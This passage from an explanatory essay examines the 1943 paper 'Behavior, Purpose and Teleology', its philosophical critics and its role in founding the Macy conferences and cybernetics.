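Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow compared the machine that misses the light to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, the disorder Rosenblueth had named when his colleagues asked about patients who overshoot. At rest, such a patient shows no obvious problem with movement. But when the patient is asked to carry a glass of water from a table to the mouth, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets closer, until the water spills. They found the resemblance so vivid that they hypothesized that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback mechanisms of purposeful movement.

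Nahas treats this as an example of how comparing organisms with machines could contribute to science, because it gave neurophysiologists a specific idea to investigate. But the resemblance alone is weak evidence. Corrections that are too strong or too late can both produce growing swings, so the tremor does not show which of these faults a healthy cerebellum prevents. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had also moved from how patients behave to what a part of the brain does, which their behavioristic method could not establish.

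The hypothesis has held up fairly well in later research. Neurologists still regard a tremor that worsens near the target as a typical sign of cerebellar damage, and the cerebellum is still central to theories of how people correct their movements. But signals from a moving arm reach the brain too late to guide the arm's fastest movements. On one influential view, the cerebellum learns to predict where the arm will be and what the movement will feel like, so the brain can make corrections before those signals arrive. This would solve the delay problem in the second numerical example. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" discusses predicting the paths of prey and projectiles but overlooks the role of predicting how an animal's own limbs will move. Researchers have since linked the cerebellum to language and other mental tasks as well, so it may do more than control movement.

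### The cat at the empty mousehole

The American philosopher Israel Scheffler imagined a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. Tugby (2024) reports in *The property of goal-directedness* that Scheffler used the example against R. B. Braithwaite, a British philosopher who had also tried to define goal-directedness by patterns of behavior. The example is at least as awkward for the 1943 essay, whose account requires signals from the goal, because it is hard to see what could send them if there is no mouse.

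Scheffler also asked how an observer can tell which goal the cat has. A crouching cat could be waiting for a mouse or a bird. The overshooting machine in the essay raises the same difficulty, because if it never reaches the light, an observer has no successes from which to infer that the light was its goal.

One reply is to consider what the cat would have done in other circumstances. If a mouse had appeared, the cat would have chased it and changed course whenever the mouse did. This reply suits the behavioristic method, because an experimenter can release a mouse and watch. It works well for the machine, whose turns follow the light even when they are too large. But most cats would also chase a bird, so the experiment shows what the cat is ready to pursue, not necessarily what it is waiting for. Tugby concludes that the most obvious versions of this reply either face counterexamples or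 become empty.

William Powers, an American control theorist, offered a better answer by putting the goal inside the system. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978), he argued that a control system compares what it senses with a reference signal, an internal standard for what it should sense, and acts to reduce the difference. In living things, processes inside the organism set the reference signal, and Powers considered "purpose" another name for it.

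The cat can therefore have an error even when there is no mouse. Its reference signal specifies something like the sight or feel of a caught mouse, and the cat sees and feels nothing of the kind. A thermostat shows why the essay's phrase "signals from the goal" was too narrow. In a cold room, the thermometer measures the present temperature. The goal is a warm room, which cannot send signals because it does not exist yet.

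Powers thought a diagram in Wiener's *Cybernetics* had obscured this point for a generation. It labels the reference signal "input", which psychologists naturally took to mean a stimulus from outside. Researchers make a similar mistake in experiments where a person has to keep a pointer on a mark, because they treat any distance between the pointer and the mark as the person's error. Powers replied that a pilot who wants to lose altitude may deliberately hold an instrument off its center mark, which an observer would wrongly count as error.

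This also answers Scheffler's question about the mouse and the bird, in the sense that the cat's reference signal determines which one it is waiting for. The observer may still be unable to find out, because according to Powers, people can detect an organism's reference signals only indirectly, from the states it acts to preserve. The reply also gives up part of the 1943 method, because it places the goal in the cat's internal organization. Garson describes a similar proposal, in which an internal representation of the goal makes a feedback system goal-directed. He points out that its supporters must then explain what makes something a representation without appealing to its function, since that would bring teleology back in.

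### Serving a purpose and having one

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, argued that a machine can serve a purpose without having one. In his view, a torpedo serves the purposes of the navy that fires it but has none of its own. Nahas places Jonas among several European philosophers who objected that cybernetics had left out the individual organism. Nahas agrees with them, and argues that a machine can borrow a purpose from its maker or user only if that person already has purposes. If so, an account of purpose should start with beings that have their own purposes rather than with machines.

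Rosenblueth and Wiener gave a partial answer in their 1950 reply to Taylor. As Tugby recounts it, they noted that a weapon might turn out to seek innocent victims, against its designer's intentions. An observer could discover that goal by watching the weapon, even though it differs from the designer's purpose. Tugby adds that explaining a machine's goal by its designer's intentions would not get rid of teleology, because an intention is also directed at a goal.

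The example shows that a machine can have a target that nobody planned, but not that reaching the target matters to the machine. An animal that regulates its blood sugar stays alive by doing so, while a torpedo destroys itself when it succeeds. Jonas's objection is therefore strong against the idea that error correction is all there is to purpose, but much weaker against the narrower claim that "teleological" describes a real pattern in behavior. The 1943 definition depends only on the narrower claim.

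Powers defended the comparison between people and machines on different grounds. He pointed out that engineers built servomechanisms to take over people's tasks, and had to study how a person perceives, compares and acts before they could imitate it. This explains why the machines resemble people, but Jonas could have agreed with all of it.

### Is feedback itself clear enough?

In *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'* (1970), the philosopher William Wimsatt observed that critics such as Taylor and Scheffler had mostly attacked the 1943 essay's behaviorism and its use of the word "teleological". He noted that they, like the essay's defenders, accepted the concept of feedback on largely intuitive grounds.

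Intuition may not be enough to decide which behavior is teleological, as the example of a spring door shows. Someone opens the door, which stretches the spring, and holds it open with a catch. When the catch is released, the door swings back from wherever it was. The energy comes from the door's own spring, so its behavior is active in the essay's sense. Its distance from the closed position also controls its movement, because the spring pulls harder the further open the door is, and the door may even overshoot if it has too little damping. Hardly anyone would call this door teleological, but "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" never defines "signal" precisely enough to exclude the pull of a spring.

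The obvious fix is to require that one part measure the error and another supply the power. In a heating system, cutting the wire between the thermostat and the furnace ends the regulation but leaves both devices working. The spring in the door does both jobs, so they can't be disconnected in this way. The American philosopher Ernest Nagel made a related point about the governor that regulates a steam engine's speed, because once someone disconnects it, its arms no longer respond to the engine. Bedau objects that shattering a bowl likewise stops it from returning a marble to the bottom. The two cases are not quite parallel, since a broken bowl can no longer push the marble anywhere, while the engine still runs. But this test requires looking inside the object, which the behavioristic method leaves aside.

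Garson explains that later definitions of goal-directedness required only that a system reach the same state from different starting points and despite disturbances, so pendulums and marbles in bowls qualified. Specifying negative feedback helps to exclude them. It may also exclude too much, because a body that fails to get rid of excess water through the kidneys may do so by sweating, and no single feedback loop clearly governs both.

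Letting the observer decide whether something has a goal does not help much either, though the 1943 phrase "interpreted as the purpose" might suggest doing so. Bedau argues that undiscovered species have goals that nobody takes an interest in, and that wanting a marble to return to the bottom of a bowl does not give the marble a goal.

### Where goals come from

All of these accounts begin with a goal already in place. A person sets a thermostat's goal by turning the dial. Powers locates an animal's goal in a reference signal, but the processes that set that signal still need an explanation. Natural selection can explain why cats hunt mice, but not why this cat is waiting at a mousehole instead of sleeping. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama look for an explanation in how an organism's goals and its habits of perception and action depend on one another.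 On their account, failure appears as a lack of coordination among them.

In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a September 2026 paper on AI assistants, Ferreira credits Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow with making goal-directedness something engineers could build. But he argues that feedback explains only how a system pursues a target that is already active, not how one of many possible targets becomes active.

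## How did the paper help to start the Macy conferences and cybernetics?

Rosenblueth presented the main ideas of "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" at a New York meeting about eight months before the essay appeared. Two of his listeners later pushed for the Macy conferences, ten interdisciplinary meetings held from 1946 to 1953 on feedback and related subjects.

### The talk in May 1942

The Josiah Macy, Jr. Foundation, a New York charity for medical research, held its Cerebral Inhibition Meeting on 13–15 May 1942. Frank Fremont-Smith, the head of its medical office, invited about 20 people, including psychiatrists, physiologists and psychologists. Milton Erickson spoke on hypnotism and Howard Liddell on conditioned reflexes. Wiener did not attend, so Rosenblueth spoke for all three collaborators.

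According to the American Society for Cybernetics' *The Coalescence of Cybernetics*, Rosenblueth's talk overshadowed the planned program. He compared machines and organisms that seem to pursue goals, and explained their behavior by feedback from what they had just done. The audience included the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson, the psychiatrist Lawrence Kubie, and Lawrence Frank, a former executive of the foundation. It also included Warren McCulloch, a psychiatrist at the University of Illinois who studied how the brain's cortex is organized. Rosenblueth and all five of these listeners later belonged to the core group of the Macy conferences.

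Mead later said that she was so absorbed in the talk that she broke a tooth without noticing. McCulloch began pressing Fremont-Smith for a follow-up conference soon after the meeting, and Bateson did the same as soon as the war ended. Their requests are better evidence that the talk made an impression than Mead's story, which rests on her memory.

### Two papers from 1943

By the time the essay appeared in January 1943, some of the people most important to its later influence had already heard its argument. Wiener wrote in 1948 that he and Rosenblueth had regarded the essay as "only a statement of program for a large body of experimental work". They hoped to do that work at their own independent institute.

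McCulloch and Walter Pitts, a young logician, published a very different paper the same year, "A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity". They treated a nerve cell as a switch that fires only when enough of its inputs are active. A cell with two inputs computes "and" if it fires only when both are active, or "or" if one active input is enough. McCulloch and Pitts showed that networks of such cells can carry out the operations of formal logic.

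Asaro, in *An historical essay on cybernetics*, notes that people often date the birth of cybernetics to "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" and McCulloch and Pitts's paper on neural networks. McCulloch had heard Rosenblueth speak, but the neural model grew out of mathematical logic and owed little to the essay. Some of its networks contain loops, but a signal that travels around a loop does not necessarily correct an error. The two papers are more alike in method. Sugimoto (杉本), in *ウィーナーの「サイバネティクス」構想の変遷*, a study of Wiener's letters and conference records, points out that McCulloch and Pitts treated each nerve cell as a black box, much as Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow treated a whole animal.

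Wiener and Bigelow reportedly recommended the neural paper to John von Neumann, a mathematician in Princeton who was starting work on high-speed computers. The comparison between nerve cells and computer circuits interested him and brought him into Wiener's circle. Pitts came to MIT in the autumn of 1943 to work with Wiener, who showed him that vacuum tubes could serve as the switches in his networks.

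### The Teleological Society

In December 1944, Wiener, von Neumann and Howard Aiken, who was building a computer at Harvard, proposed a group called the Teleological Society. In their invitation to Herman Goldstine, an Army mathematician working on computers, they described teleology as the study of purpose in conduct. They expected to study how people and animals achieve purposes and how mechanical and electrical devices can imitate them. The word "imitate" is weaker than the language of the 1943 paper, in which Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow classed a target-seeking torpedo's own behavior as purposeful.

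The society met in Princeton on 6–7 January 1945. Wiener later placed the meeting in the winter of 1943–44, but the letters Sugimoto cites confirm the 1945 date. Of the ten people Sugimoto lists, six worked on computing, three worked on the nervous system, including McCulloch and Pitts, and the tenth was Wiener. Rosenblueth, who had left for Mexico, and Bigelow were not on the list, so Wiener was the only one of the paper's three authors who took part.

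Afterwards von Neumann circulated four research topics: filtering and prediction, computing for statistics, computing for differential equations, and neurology. None of them was purposeful behavior, the essay's subject, from which the group had taken its name. Wiener noticed a related gap. He told Rosenblueth that the meeting had been a great success, but wrote to von Neumann the same day that nobody had been assigned the step from computing machines to control machines, which included using feedback to detect what a machine's moving parts had actually done. Wiener also told Rosenblueth that he would not be satisfied unless Rosenblueth and Bigelow joined the work.

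The society never met again. Sugimoto attributes this to von Neumann's decision to turn down a position at MIT.

### The first Macy conference

Fremont-Smith had meanwhile started to arrange the conference that McCulloch wanted. He first planned to invite biologists, neurophysiologists and mathematicians, but Bateson persuaded him to add social scientists. The group met in New York on 8–9 March 1946, with McCulloch as chair. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow were all among its 21 core members.

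The first morning had little to do with the essay. Von Neumann explained digital computers and compared vacuum tubes with nerve cells. He mentioned at the start that the group was interested in complicated "purposive" mechanisms, but said nothing more about purpose or feedback. The neurophysiologist Rafael Lorente de Nó spoke about the electrical properties of nerve cells.

Wiener and Rosenblueth spoke that afternoon. Wiener contrasted eighteenth-century clockwork figures with modern devices for aiming guns and controlling aircraft. The modern devices, he said, have sense organs connected to the machine's center by a communication channel. He also distinguished feedback that keeps a machine in a steady state from feedback that brings it to a goal, and emphasized goal-reaching because both animals and machines do it. Rosenblueth then applied Wiener's account of feedback to the nervous system,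 with examples from several disorders, including nystagmus, in which the eyes swing involuntarily from side to side. According to the American Society for Cybernetics' *The Macy Conferences*, his presentation of purposive behavior was much like the one he had given in 1942.

Wiener later argued that control engineering is essentially communication engineering, a point the 1943 essay had not developed. He reasoned that the signal controlling a machine needs very little power. A thermostat, for example, sends a weak signal to a furnace that produces a great deal of heat. The message is what matters, and the same theory of messages could cover telephones, computers, nerves and conversations between people.

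Sugimoto argues that feedback alone could not unite Wiener's work on control, which dealt mostly with continuous quantities, with von Neumann's work on digital computers and logic, so Wiener used communication to connect them. This seems right, especially given von Neumann's list of topics the year before. Feedback had become one topic among many in *Time, Communication, and the Nervous System*, a paper Wiener presented that October.

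The idea of the message came from Wiener's wartime work. He had already described control signals as messages in a secret report on prediction in February 1942, before Rosenblueth's talk. Some of the main ideas of cybernetics therefore came directly from the predictor project rather than through the essay.

### Experiments in Mexico

Wiener and Rosenblueth had also begun the experimental program they had promised. During a ten-week visit to Mexico in 1945, they studied how impulses travel through heart muscle, which they considered simpler than the connections between nerve cells. They began a theory of flutter, a rapid but regular heartbeat, as a wave of excitation that keeps circling through the muscle. They also developed a possible explanation of fibrillation, in which the muscle contracts chaotically. Nothing in a circling wave measures the distance to a goal, so this work was only loosely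 related to the essay's claim about purpose. Wiener acknowledged that their early results needed considerable revision.

The following summer, Wiener and Rosenblueth took up a problem that came directly from feedback. In some patients with nerve damage, a muscle that a doctor suddenly stretches will contract and relax rhythmically, which physiologists call clonus. They wanted to know whether this was the same kind of failure as hunting, the oscillation of a steering engine around its target position.

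They worked mainly with cats, first disabling the higher brain under ether and later cutting the spinal cord at chest level. They detached one end of the quadriceps, a thigh muscle, and fixed it to a lever under known tension. They often gave the cat strychnine to strengthen its reflexes. They then loaded the muscle until a tap set off clonus, and recorded its contractions and electrical activity.

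The signals in this reflex travel in a loop. A nerve makes the muscle contract, sense organs in the muscle detect the change, and another nerve carries their signals back to the spinal cord, where they affect the next command to the muscle. If the loop causes clonus, the speed of the rhythm should depend on how long signals take to pass through each part of the loop. If the hanging load causes it instead, as with a weight bouncing on a spring, changing the load should change the rhythm considerably.

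Wiener and Rosenblueth found that the load mattered much less than they had expected, and that the rhythm depended mostly on the properties of the loop. They also measured how single impulses passed through the loop's parts, and from these measurements they calculated the rhythm with the methods engineers used to analyze hunting in machines. They had to work with the logarithm of the number of nerve impulses per second, because the loop behaved much more like a simple linear system on that scale. They calculated a rate of about 13.9 contractions per second. The observed rates ranged from 7 to 30 but mostly fell between about 12 and 17.

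Wiener called this agreement excellent under the circumstances. It was better evidence than the essay's comparison between a patient with a tremor and an overshooting machine, because he and Rosenblueth had predicted the rhythm from separate measurements of the parts. Still, a single calculated figure in the middle of a fairly wide range is not a very demanding test. Wiener thought they should repeat the experiments before publishing, because they had worked too briefly and under too much pressure, and he conceded that the repetition might refute their results.

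The experiment also tested only part of the 1943 account. It supported the claim that a feedback loop in an animal can oscillate as a servomechanism does. But a cat with a severed spinal cord is not trying to do anything with its leg, so clonus cannot show that feedback explains purpose. The experiment could not test the hypothesis about the cerebellum either, because the cut had separated the leg's reflexes from the cerebellum. Wiener and Rosenblueth had also abandoned the behavioristic method in this experiment, since their calculation depended on measuring the animal's internal parts.

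Wiener and Rosenblueth presented the results at the second Macy conference in the autumn of 1946. The Rockefeller Foundation then backed a five-year collaboration, with Wiener spending six months of every other year in Mexico and Rosenblueth spending six months of the years between at MIT. One of the two foundation officials they had approached was Warren Weaver, who had supervised Wiener's wartime predictor project.

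### From "teleological" to "cybernetics"

The Macy group changed the title of its conferences three times, and the changes show how the essay's vocabulary came and went.

| Conferences | Title |
|---|---|
| March 1946 | Feedback Mechanisms and Circular Causal Systems in Biological and Social Systems |
| October 1946, March 1947 | Teleological Mechanisms and Circular Causal Systems |
| October 1947 to March 1949 | Circular Causal and Feedback Mechanisms in Biological and Social Systems |
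| From March 1950 | Cybernetics: Circular Causal and Feedback Mechanisms in Biological and Social Systems |

In October 1946 "teleological" replaced "feedback" in the title of the main Macy conference, in keeping with the essay's definition. Bateson organized a meeting for social scientists that September called "Teleological Mechanisms in Society", and Frank arranged another on teleological mechanisms at the New York Academy of Sciences just after the October conference. McCulloch and Pitts also referred to "the theory of teleological mechanisms" in *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*. A year later, though, the word was gone from the main conference's title.

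"Circular causal" fits the essay less well, because Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had called purposefulness independent of causality.

Wiener coined "cybernetics" in the summer of 1947 from the Greek word for a steersman. The following year he published *Cybernetics*, which he dedicated to Rosenblueth. He wanted the word to honor James Clerk Maxwell's 1868 paper on governors, because "governor" comes from a Latin version of the same Greek word. The word also referred to ships' steering engines.

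The conferences took the name "Cybernetics" at the suggestion of Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian physicist who joined the group in March 1949 and agreed to edit its proceedings. He was still learning English and found the original long title daunting. The others approved the new name enthusiastically, and von Foerster later recalled that Wiener left the room to hide his tears.

Some participants thought much less of the meetings. Max Delbrück, a physicist who had turned to genetics, attended in the spring of 1948 because von Neumann had wanted a geneticist in the group. He never returned, and in the 1960s he told the historian Steve Heims that the conference was "vacuous in the extreme and positively inane". His verdict is weak evidence about the series as a whole, because he gave it long afterwards and had attended only one meeting, which spent its first day on language. Nor is it evidence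 about the 1943 essay. Among other critics, the psychoanalyst Erik Erikson disliked the conferences' focus on machines, and the psychologist Molly Harrower resigned after the group treated a colleague's talk harshly.

### How much credit does the paper deserve?

Mead called the essay the first great paper on cybernetics. Gaian Systems recounts that she and Bateson gave a long interview about those years to *CoEvolution Quarterly* in 1976. Pickering describes the essay as "central to the foundation of cybernetics". Whitaker (2003), in *The Macy Conferences*, an essay on the American Society for Cybernetics' website, places the decisive moment even earlier, at the Cerebral Inhibition Meeting. He argues that the field's basic agenda was already recognizable there, and that the later conferences amplified it but added little except the name and some information theory.

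Whitaker is right about how the conferences started. McCulloch and Bateson, who lobbied for them, had heard Rosenblueth speak in 1942, while Wiener and von Neumann did little to set them up. But this is evidence that the talk was important, rather than the printed paper. McCulloch was asking for a follow-up before the paper was in print, and he already knew Rosenblueth and Wiener. The paper let people who had missed the meeting read the argument, but it is hard to find an organizer who got involved because of it.

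His claim that the conferences added little is less convincing. Von Neumann spoke on digital computers on the first morning in 1946, and McCulloch explained at the same conference how networks of artificial nerve cells could handle logic. Neither subject was part of Rosenblueth's argument in 1942. Participants also argued for years about whether the brain works more like a digital computer or an analog one, and the essay's account of feedback was not enough to settle the question. McCulloch titled his later memoir of the field *Recollections of the Many Sources of Cybernetics*.

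The essay's clearest influence was the idea that goal-seeking in animals and machines could be a single subject of research. Without Rosenblueth's talk, Wiener and von Neumann would probably still have brought engineers, computer designers and neurophysiologists together, because the neural model and the new computers gave them enough reason to meet. Mead and Bateson would have been much less likely to attend.
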